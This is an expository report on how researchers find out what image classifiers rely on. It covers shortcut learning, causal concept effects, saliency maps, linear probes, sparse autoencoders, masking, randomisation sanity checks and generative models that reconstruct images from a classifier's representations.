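# Using generative models to find out what an image classifier relies on

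## What it means for a classifier to rely on something

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", the ten digits, or the thousand categories in the ImageNet photograph collection. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks. Engineers supply labelled examples and a training procedure that adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network labels most of the examples correctly. Because nobody writes down the rules the network uses to choose a label, researchers have to find out by experiment which features of a picture it uses. Some use generative models, which are networks that produce images, to make pictures meant to show what a particular classifier responds to, what it ignores and what information it keeps.

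### From pixels to a decision

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes these through a sequence of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The vector or grid of numbers that a layer produces is the classifier's *representation* of the image at that layer. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex patterns.

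We can cut the network in two at any layer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the part before the cut a feature extractor and the part after it a downstream head. The extractor turns the image x into a representation a, and the head turns a into scores. If the cut comes just before the last layer, the head is usually linear, so the raw score for class k, called its *logit*, is w_k · a + b_k, where the vector w_k and the number b_k are learned. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. It then chooses the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, a single logit is enough, and a positive value means "smiling".

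Logits often show small effects more clearly than probabilities do. With two classes, a logit of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.998 and a logit of 10 to 0.99995, so a large change in the logit can barely change the probability.

### Shortcuts

Suppose someone trains a smile classifier on portraits, and most of the smiling ones come from an agency that prints a copyright tag in the corner. A network can then get most training labels right from the corner alone. Delzer and Bender created almost the same situation with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, by stamping a watermark in the bottom right of every image, usually bold on smiling faces and usually faint on the others. They then drew heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its estimated contribution to the classifier's score. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark. On some smiling faces the shape of the mouth seemed to contribute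 nothing, and on one unsmiling face a bold watermark counted against the correct answer.

Ordinary testing does not show which feature a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard fully connected network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training data equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on images sampled in the same way cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that, like this one, succeeds on data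 like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which this definition combines. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to the intended task, whether it comes from the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) or from how the data was collected (only the waterbird photographs carry a signature). It gives rise to a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. So a dataset full of tagged smiles does not show whether the classifier uses the tag. For convenience, this report uses *shortcut* to mean any feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, whether or not a given classifier relies on it.

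### Reliance

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. The ideal test for the copyright tag is to remove it from a portrait without changing the face, the smile or the lighting, then compare the logits before and after.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a formula. For a concept C that is either present or absent, and a classifier f applied to images I, the effect is

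E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E is an average over images. The "do" comes from causal inference and marks an intervention that sets C to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. Selecting the images where C is already 1 is different, because those images also differ from the rest in other ways. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which cars and bicycles appear together with a correlation of 0.8. A good bicycle classifier may not rely on cars, so erasing them barely changes its output, but it will still predict "bicycle" more often on images with cars.

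They also ran a version of this where they could compute the right answer. Each image held one bar, and the network had to tell whether it was horizontal or vertical. 90% of the horizontal bars were red, and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. When they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the prediction did not change, so the effect of colour was zero. A widely used method that scores concepts without intervening on the image gave colour an importance of 1.0, probably because colour was correlated with the label.

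Because the formula averages over images, a feature that raises the logit on half of them and lowers it by the same amount on the other half gets an effect of zero, even though the classifier relies on it. Looking at the individual changes, or at their absolute size, avoids this problem.

Deciding *how much* a classifier relies on something is harder than deciding whether it does, because the answer depends on how large a change one makes. The dispute about shape and texture is an example. Earlier experiments used pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and networks trained on ImageNet tended to label that picture "elephant". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that these experiments show which cue a network follows when cues conflict, which may not be the cue it depends on in ordinary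 pictures. They suppressed one type of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They used hand-designed image statistics to estimate how much each distortion reduces the differences between categories, then compared distortions that reduced them by similar amounts. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from warped shape, the reverse of the earlier result. They had also replaced the shuffling with a smooth warp, so the reversal may be partly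 due to the new distortion as well as to the matching. Either way, a claim that a classifier relies more on one feature than on another means little without a definition of what counts as an equal change in each.

### Information that the classifier keeps but may not use

*Retained information* is whatever one can recover from a representation, whether or not the decision uses it. For example, a layer can accurately encode a smile even if the classification head gives that information zero weight.

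Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can represent a feature that its predictions ignore. In one set of experiments, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. During training, both halves always agreed with the label. On test images where the halves disagreed, the network scored 0% in the worst group because it followed the digit every time. Yet when the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the network's last convolutional representation, using examples in which the digit no longer predicted the answer, that classifier distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. This worked much less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is harder still to classify, and the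 digit matched the label perfectly in training.

In their bird experiments, they trained a network on images in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. It classified 38.4% of the worst group correctly when they mixed birds and backgrounds, and 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, and it also used them to classify images, since a grey background gave it no other information. The class logits were roughly the sum of a contribution from the background and one from the bird, so the classifier relied on both, and the background outweighed the bird when they conflicted.

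Information can also be easiest to read in layers where the network doesn't use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, to count simple shapes. In the final layers, they could read the total count from the vectors of patches containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in the corresponding vectors from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, they could read the count only poorly from these vectors, yet swapping them changed the answer. The study tested one small model on synthetic images, but it shows that readable information can overstate or understate what a model uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, accordingly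 treat readable information as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses, to be tested by intervention.

### Adversarial changes

Reliance is defined in terms of changing a *feature*, so for images the definition depends heavily on what counts as a feature. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that a hardly perceptible perturbation, computed to increase the network's error, can make it misclassify a picture. An *adversarial change* is one that flips the classifier's output without altering anything a person would recognise as a feature. The usual formal definition replaces the person's judgement with a limit on the size of the change. Given an image x, an attack searches for a perturbation δ such that the network's top class for x + δ is wrong and no entry of δ exceeds a small bound in magnitude, commonly 8/255 of the full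 brightness range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% accuracy under such attacks. More than a decade of work has made networks more robust, but none is close to the robustness of human vision.

The smallest change that flips an image classifier's decision may not explain that decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, pointed out that looking for such a change as an explanation is the same optimisation problem as looking for an adversarial example, which is to find the x′ closest to x that receives a different label. The answer is informative for a loan application ("an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000") because each input number means something to the applicant, whereas a single pixel value means nothing in particular.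 Browne and Swift doubted that a better measure of distance would help, since other researchers had flipped classifiers' decisions by changing one clearly visible pixel, and the result still explained nothing.

Some researchers hold that adversarial patterns are real features that predict the label but are invisible to people. If they are right, a classifier relies on these patterns, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete. Methods that use generative models, however, mostly look for features a person could name and try to exclude the invisible ones.

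### Generative models and the generative prior

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is trained as two networks. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called a code and typically a few hundred numbers long, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator scores its images as real. After training, only the generator is needed. Each code gives one image, and nearby codes give similar images, so moving through the codes changes a face gradually. A basic GAN has no direct way to find the code for an existing photograph. One has to search for it or train another network to estimate it, and the resulting image usually doesn't match the photograph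 exactly.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise of a known strength to real images and teaches a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean picture remains. It can also modify a photograph. One adds enough noise to wipe out fine detail but leave the layout, and the model then redraws the lost detail as it denoises. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write this as d(d(…d(x + ε))), where x is the photograph, ε is the noise and d is one denoising step.

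An *invertible network* maps each image to a code and back without loss. Every layer must be reversible, which limits the choice of layers and requires the code to contain as many numbers as the image. Training pushes the codes of real images towards a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in each coordinate. Because the map is invertible, the probability density of an image x follows from that of its code u: log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂x)|, where the last term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around x. A real photograph has exactly one code, which one can alter and decode into a new image.

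All three learn from their training images which pictures are plausible. This knowledge, called the *generative prior*, does not depend on the classifier under study, and it makes these models useful against adversarial changes. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) computed an attack on a classifier through a diffusion model. This turned changes that would otherwise have looked like noise into ones a person could interpret, without altering the classifier.

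The prior also adds content of its own. A generator trained on the tagged portraits will tend to draw a tag in the corner when it generates a smiling face, because smiles and tags went together in its training images. It will do so even if the corner has no effect on the classifier's output. Goyal and colleagues, who used a generative model to carry out their interventions, warned that a model used to add a bicycle may also add a car. Someone looking at the finished picture cannot tell which parts are due to the classifier.

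Researchers combine generators with classifiers in four main ways. A conditional generator produces images that match a classifier's representation or output. Activation maximisation optimises an image, often through a generator's latent code, to maximise one unit or class logit. A counterfactual edit alters the classifier's decision by making a small, realistic change to a real photograph. Infilling hides part of a photograph, uses a generator to fill the gap plausibly, and records how the classifier's output changes. Other methods generate no images, such as saliency maps, which score the pixels of an existing image, and linear probes, which predict an attribute from a representation.

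### A case with two attributes

It is easier to see where these methods agree in a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose every image has just two attributes, z1 and z2. Across the dataset, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The classifier's logit equals z1, so it outputs "smiling" whenever z1 is above zero.

If z2 is held fixed, raising z1 by one unit raises the logit by one, but if z1 is held fixed, the logit does not change however much z2 is raised. The classifier therefore relies on z1 and does not rely on z2. Even so, z2 predicts the classifier's output well. Its correlation with the logit over the dataset is 0.8, but only because its correlation with z1 is also 0.8.

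The set-up doesn't specify what z1 and z2 represent. If z1 is the boldness of the copyright tag and z2 is the breadth of the smile, the classifier takes a shortcut. If the two are swapped, it works as intended, and it is wrong to say that it relies on the tag. The set-up also doesn't specify what information the classifier retains, since an earlier layer could encode z2 in full even though the logit doesn't use it.

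## Probing without generated images

Saliency maps, linear probes, concept vectors, sorted photographs, sparse autoencoders and masks all work on images that already exist. The case with two attributes is a convenient check on them because we know that the classifier relies on z1 and ignores the correlated z2.

### Saliency maps

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a logit is to each pixel. If s(x) is the logit for image x, backpropagation gives the gradient ∇s(x), which has one entry per pixel and colour channel. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that value alone changes slightly. Taking absolute values and combining the three channels gives a heatmap. For a linear classifier with s(x) = w · x + b, the gradient is w for every image. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes, so removing an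 object may change the logit a lot even where the gradient is close to zero.

Maps of the plain gradient tend to look like noise. Common remedies are to multiply the gradient by the pixel values, or to average it over noisy copies of the image or along a path from a blank image to the real one. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes give much cleaner maps without these remedies. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result for two-layer networks that helps explain why. As the network and the dataset grow and the permitted attack shrinks, adversarial training favours, among the classifiers that predict best, those whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values. Such gradients tend to be close to zero at most pixels. A clean map therefore partly reflects how the network was trained, and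 a noisy map may accurately show that the network's gradients are noisy.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) gives a coarser map of regions. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids, one for each pattern the layer detects. For each grid A_k, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over all positions to get a weight α_k. The map is max(0, Σ α_k A_k), stretched to the size of the image, and it is bright where the layer detects patterns that raise the logit. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues drew such maps for waterbirds pasted onto land backgrounds. The bright area spread over the background in an ordinarily trained network, but was concentrated on the bird after they retrained the network to ignore backgrounds.

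### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum can read an attribute from a representation. One runs labelled images through the classifier, stores the representation a of each image at some layer, and fits

g(a) = v · a + c

so that g is positive for images with the attribute and negative for the rest. The classifier itself does not change. The probe's accuracy on images held back from the fitting measures how readable the attribute is.

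Suppose that a layer of the two-attribute classifier outputs a = (z1, z2) and the head has weights w = (1, 0), so the logit is z1. A probe with v = (0, 1) and c = 0 returns z2 exactly for every image, although the classifier's decision does not rely on z2 at all.

Probes can also overstate what a layer contains. If the layer keeps only z1, the best linear guess at z2 is 0.8 × z1, which accounts for 64% of the variance in z2. If both attributes are normally distributed, z1 and z2 have the same sign in about 80% of images. So a probe for z2 can reach about 80% accuracy on a layer that has no separate record of z2. Testing the probe on images in which the two attributes are uncorrelated would reveal this.

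Fel and colleagues built a realistic version of the toy case. They froze DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, and trained only a head to separate waterbirds from landbirds. All 2,066 training birds appeared on the background typical of their class, so the head could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. To discourage it from using the background, the researchers estimated the direction v in which the representation moves when the background changes, and added a penalty to the training objective. In its simplest form, the penalty is the average of (∇s(a) · v)², the squared slope of the logit along v. With a linear head, all seven versions they tried reached over 95% accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

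A probe could still detect the background as well as before, because the frozen network produces the same representation with any head. No probe on that layer can therefore tell a classifier whose head relies on the background from one whose head ignores it.

### Information that reaches the logits

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether irrelevant information disappears by the time a network produces its output. The study used three vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. The researchers asked each model whether a certain object was in the image and told it to reply in one word. The images were 2,400 computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple solids, plus everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the logits for the first word of the reply. A language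 model has one logit for every word or word fragment it could produce, and the researchers varied how many of the highest logits the probes could use.

In one test, the question was about something other than people, and the probe had to predict whether the photograph contained a person. The table gives the average of its accuracy on photographs with a person and its accuracy on those without, so chance is 0.50.

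| What the probe could use | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two top logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| About 66 to 82 top logits | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Several hundred top logits | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Several hundred, with only the 20 highest visible per reply | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Best internal layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The probe detected no leak from the two logits that decide the answer, and detected one only when it could use dozens of others. Results for the drawn scenes were similar. The average error in counting the objects nobody had asked about was 1.78 with two logits, between 1.17 and 1.27 with 66 to 82, and between 0.60 and 0.73 with the best internal layer. Probes for the colour, size, material and shape of those objects were less successful. With 66 to 82 logits, scores for two of the four properties rose to between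 0.59 and 0.70, while the other two stayed at chance.

Unlike plain classifiers, these models have a vocabulary with words for many of the things in a photograph, which may be why their unused logits are so informative. A smile classifier with one logit can hold far less information about an image, and an ImageNet classifier with a thousand is somewhere in between. Still, the experiment shows that a long list of logits can contain much more information about an image than the answer does. This information also makes it possible to train generators that reconstruct images from logits.

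### Concept vectors

A concept vector v is a direction in a representation that stands for a concept such as "striped" or "water in the background". To find it, one either subtracts the average representation of images without the concept from that of images with it, or trains a linear probe to distinguish the two groups and uses its weights. The slope of the logit along this direction, ∇s(a) · v, estimates how the class score would change with a little more of the concept. The best-known version, by Kim and colleagues (2018), reports the share of a class's images for which the slope is positive. A method of this kind produced the misleading score for colour in the experiment with coloured bars.

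In the two-attribute case, where a = (z1, z2), such an error can arise when we subtract the average representation of images with low z2 from that of images with high z2. Because the attributes are correlated, images with high z2 also tend to have high z1, and the difference points along (0.8, 1). The logit rises in that direction, so the classifier appears to rely on z2. The error disappears if the two groups have the same distribution of z1. This is why Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background.

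In this example the weights of a probe would have given the right direction, (0, 1), but they do not always. Suppose the layer outputs a = (z1 + z2, z2) and the head uses only the first number, so the logit is z1 + z2 and the classifier relies on both attributes. The best probe for z2 uses only the second number, so its direction is (0, 1), and the slope of the logit along it is zero. But raising z2 by one moves the representation by (1, 1), and the logit rises along that direction. Fel and colleagues show that a linear head does not rely on a concept exactly when w · v = 0, where v is the direction in which the representation moves when the concept changes. A probe finds the direction in which the concept is easiest to detect, which may differ from v. In their bird experiments, penalising the difference of averages gave about 90% accuracy in the worst group, while penalising the direction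 of a probe fitted to the same images gave about 80%.

### Sorted photographs and sparse autoencoders

If nobody knows in advance which attribute to look for, a simple option is to run a large collection of real photographs through the classifier, sort them by how strongly they activate a particular unit, and look at the top few. These photographs may have more than one thing in common. In the two-attribute case, images with z1 near 2 have an average z2 of about 1.6. If z1 is the boldness of the copyright tag and z2 is the breadth of the smile, the photographs with the highest logits will show both bold tags and broad smiles, and a viewer will probably notice the smiles.

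Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their galleries hard to interpret. One explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has units, each as a direction that overlaps with others. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a representation a into a longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then back again:

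h = σ(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc),  â = W_dec h + b_pre.

The function σ sets negative numbers to zero or keeps only the few largest. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|h_j|, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many active features. Each column of W_dec is a candidate direction, and h_j measures how strongly it is present. In vision, researchers often train the autoencoder on the vectors of individual image patches, so that each feature also has a location. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes picking a patch in one image and using these features to find similar patches in others.

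Fel and colleagues applied the idea to chest X-rays. Their classifier was supposed to detect a collapsed lung, but in its training images every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the underlying network and selected the 120 features that best separated the two classes. For each feature, a language model received the five X-rays that activated it most strongly and rated how likely the highlighted structure was to be a spurious cue. Even with a prompt that never mentioned drains, the language model flagged drains, along with electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Penalising reliance on these features raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the accuracy of the same kind of head trained on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so small differences between methods mean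 little, but the improvement over ordinary training is large.

It is less clear whether the features of a sparse autoencoder generally correspond to things people recognise. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from language models. A language model is given captions of image patches and a feature's activations on them, and describes what the feature might represent. It then uses this description to predict the feature's activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. The researchers checked this score in a user study and compared it with the standard measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another, so a good result on any of them is weak evidence that people can understand the features.

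### Masking and ablation

Masking is closer to the definition of reliance than the methods above, because it changes the image and measures the effect on the output. It covers a region, typically with grey, and computes how much the logit drops. *Ablation* changes a representation inside the network, for example by replacing its component along a concept vector with the value from another image.

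Fel and colleagues used masking to check classifiers that they had trained to rely on particular parts of an image. They froze DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and trained pairs of heads on it for several ImageNet categories. They trained the two heads in each pair to rely on different parts of the same images, which they specified using the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then masked each part and, as a control, an equal area elsewhere in the image. For chain saws, masking the saw lowered the saw-based head's logit by about 63%, and masking the wood raised it slightly. The wood-based head's logit fell by about 75% when they masked the wood and hardly at all when they masked the saw. For parachutes, masking the canopy lowered the canopy-based head's logit by 29%, and masking the person lowered the person-based head's logit by 60%. Masking the other part lowered each logit by at most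 5%.

One head for golf balls was trained to rely on a watermark if there was one and on the ball otherwise. In images with a watermark, masking it lowered the logit by about 33%, compared with 6% for masking the ball. In images without one, the head behaved like a head trained to rely on the ball. An average over all images would have hidden the difference between these two behaviours.

Control masks matter because a photograph with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data. If covering the copyright tag lowers a smile logit from 6 to 4, and covering an equal area in the opposite corner lowers it to 5, about half of the first drop is probably due to the rectangle itself. A control of equal area doesn't completely remove the problem, because a grey patch over a mouth is stranger than one over a plain wall, and a mask that follows a bird's outline still shows that outline.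 Filling the gap with plausible content would avoid this, but it requires a generator.

Masking one region at a time can also miss reliance. Before the retraining, the parachute logit fell by only about 7% when the researchers masked the canopy and by about 7% when they masked the person. The classifier may have depended little on either, or either one may have been enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in this field, gives a minimal example of the problem. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is on if at least one of them is on. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. "Only A", "only B" and "both" all fit the results, and preferring the simplest explanation does not help, since the first two are equally simple. Switching on either unit alone while X is off turns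 the output on, which shows that "both" is correct.

### Explanations of random networks

The salmon in that title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain regions responding to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of statistical tests. The equivalent for neural networks is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces an explanation.

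Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018 by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Some popular methods still produced maps that outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge detector would. This shows that a map can look convincing without depending on what the classifier has learned. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so the result does not discredit all saliency maps.

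Probes have a similar weakness. For the position paper, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal layers of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random layer scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can often still detect whatever was easy to detect in the input.

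Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders by randomising either the network or the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network. Autoencoders trained on random language models often got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real ones. But features from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while features from the random models stayed simple. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their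 reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

Apart from the saliency result, this evidence comes from language models and artificial data. Random layers also preserve much of an image, so vision models probably have the same problem, but its size may differ.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. In practice this means saying what the explanation is supposed to predict, reporting how much it varies across datasets and training runs, and comparing it with explicit alternatives such as random weights or shuffled labels. The comparison can be a simple test. If a method scores T on the real network, and one repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks, the p-value is

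p = (1 + number of randomised networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. Passing the test rules out one kind of false discovery, but the probe may still be reading information the classifier ignores. The test also does not help when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

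### Coverage and meaning

The great advantage of these methods is that they scale. Once someone has run a dataset through a classifier and stored the representations, fitting another probe takes very little compute, and the X-ray study could screen 120 features with one short request for each. The results are numbers, so researchers can attach error bars and compare two classifiers on the same images. These methods also use no generator, so no generative prior can add a car to an image of a bicycle.

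It is hard to say what the numbers refer to. A concept vector in the X-ray network is a list of 768 numbers, and people name it by looking at sorted images or by choosing the examples that define it, either of which can introduce a correlated attribute. A heatmap shows where a region is but not what about it matters. If masking the corner of a portrait lowers the smile logit, the cause could be the boldness of the tag, its lettering, or the presence of something pale against a dark jacket. Masking also doesn't show how the tag would have to look for the classifier to change its answer, because finding that out requires producing the altered portrait.

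## Generators conditioned on what the classifier computed

A classifier discards part of its input from layer to layer, so many different images can give the same representation. A *conditional generator* takes the representation that the classifier computed from a photograph and learns to produce new images that should have roughly the same representation. Anything the classifier kept should reappear in all of these images, so comparing several of them gives an idea of what it kept.

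### Training and sampling

The training data are pairs of an image x and its representation a = Φ(x), where Φ is the classifier up to the chosen layer. The weights of Φ stay frozen. The images need no labels, because Φ computes a from x.

Most recent work uses a diffusion model, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, write out the standard recipe. Each training step draws a time t and a noise image ε, and mixes the noise with the photograph:

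x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t increases, so late mixtures are almost pure noise. The generator ε_θ receives the mixture, the time and the representation, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, Φ(x)) − ε‖².

The only difference from ordinary diffusion training is the extra input Φ(x). Training updates θ but not Φ, so the classifier under study does not change.

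The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the noise over all photographs that fit the inputs. When x_t is nearly pure noise, almost any photograph fits. A representation that encodes "dog on grass" rules out most of them and lowers the error, so the generator learns to use it in training. If the representation contains nothing about whether the dog faces left or right, the best prediction at this noise level averages over both directions.

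To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes it step by step while holding the representation a fixed. The image is a sample from p(x | a), the distribution of images given the representation, and new starting noise gives a new sample. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) gives the usual rule for interpreting the samples, which is that the representation encodes the aspects all samples share and did not retain those that vary greatly.

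An attribute's constancy across the samples shows only that the representation predicts it, either directly or through something correlated with it. A perfect generator would choose among the images with Φ(x) = a in proportion to how common they are in its training data, so the generative prior fills in whatever the representation leaves open. In the tagged portraits, for example, nearly all samples for a smiling face will have a bold tag even if the layer encodes nothing about the corner of the picture. An unusual photograph can show whether the layer encodes the tag itself or only something correlated with it. If the samples for a smiling face without a tag also lack the tag, the layer must have kept some information about it.

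### From one reconstruction to many

Before diffusion models, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of an image one can rebuild from its representation. They started from a random image x and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to minimise ‖Φ(x) − a‖ + λR(x), where Φ(x) is the network's representation of x, a is the representation to match, and R penalises unnatural images. They found that several layers of a convolutional network keep photographically accurate information. However, the result depends strongly on the starting image, and without R it does not look like a photograph.

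*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) replaced the search with a second network that learns to map representations to images. This network recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Its pictures were blurry, as expected from training on pixel error, which is lowest for an average of all the images that fit. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) produced sharper pictures by adding a discriminator and comparing images through the features of another network. This decoder still returned only one picture per representation, so a viewer could not tell the recovered details from the invented ones.

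Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, solved this by treating the discarded information as a separate input. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code that is detailed enough to rebuild it. An invertible network then converts this code, given the representation a, into a list of numbers u. Its training loss is

½‖u‖² − log |det(∂u/∂code)|,

up to a constant. This is the change-of-variables formula for invertible networks again, and it pushes each number in u towards a standard bell curve whatever the value of a. To generate an image, one draws u at random, runs the network backwards with a fixed, and decodes the resulting code. Each u gives a different image for the same representation. The same autoencoder serves every layer and classifier, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

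Rombach and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated images and real photographs (lower is better). Quality hardly fell when images were generated from deeper layers of the classifier. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, FID was 23.6 at the last convolutional layer and 27.4 at the output, compared with 25.2 and 352.6 for the 2016 decoder. The output contains much less information than the convolutional layer, so the nearly constant quality must come mostly from the generator. This means that a realistic image is not evidence that the classifier's representation contained much information.

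### Visual detail in the logits

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a GAN to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel photographs from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. The generator takes the logit vector s and 120 random numbers. The logits control the generator's normalisation layers, where each channel y becomes

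γ(s) · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(s),

with γ and β computed from s by small networks. The discriminator is of a type called a projection discriminator. It turns an image into a vector Ψ(x) and returns the score

D(x, s) = (w₁ + W₂s) · Ψ(x).

The w₁ term scores whether the image looks real, and the W₂s term scores whether it fits the logits. A realistic picture of the wrong scene gets a low score, so the generator has to meet both criteria.

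The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds. They often lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects, such as how many hockey players were on the ice. Some of these losses make sense, because the classifiers had probably been trained on randomly mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph. With different random numbers, the generator often mirrored an image horizontally but never turned it upside down. This alone does not show that the logits encode which way is up, because upside-down dogs are so rare in ImageNet that the generator would not produce them anyway.

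Teterwak and colleagues also compared classifiers. In each of three comparisons, they showed four people 64 photographs and asked which of two reconstructions was closer to the original. The participants preferred reconstructions from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 to those from a standard one 76.5% of the time, and the new method to the 2016 decoder 87.5% of the time. The split between a standard ResNet and a standard Inception network was 52.7% to 47.3%, which is within the range of chance for 256 judgements.

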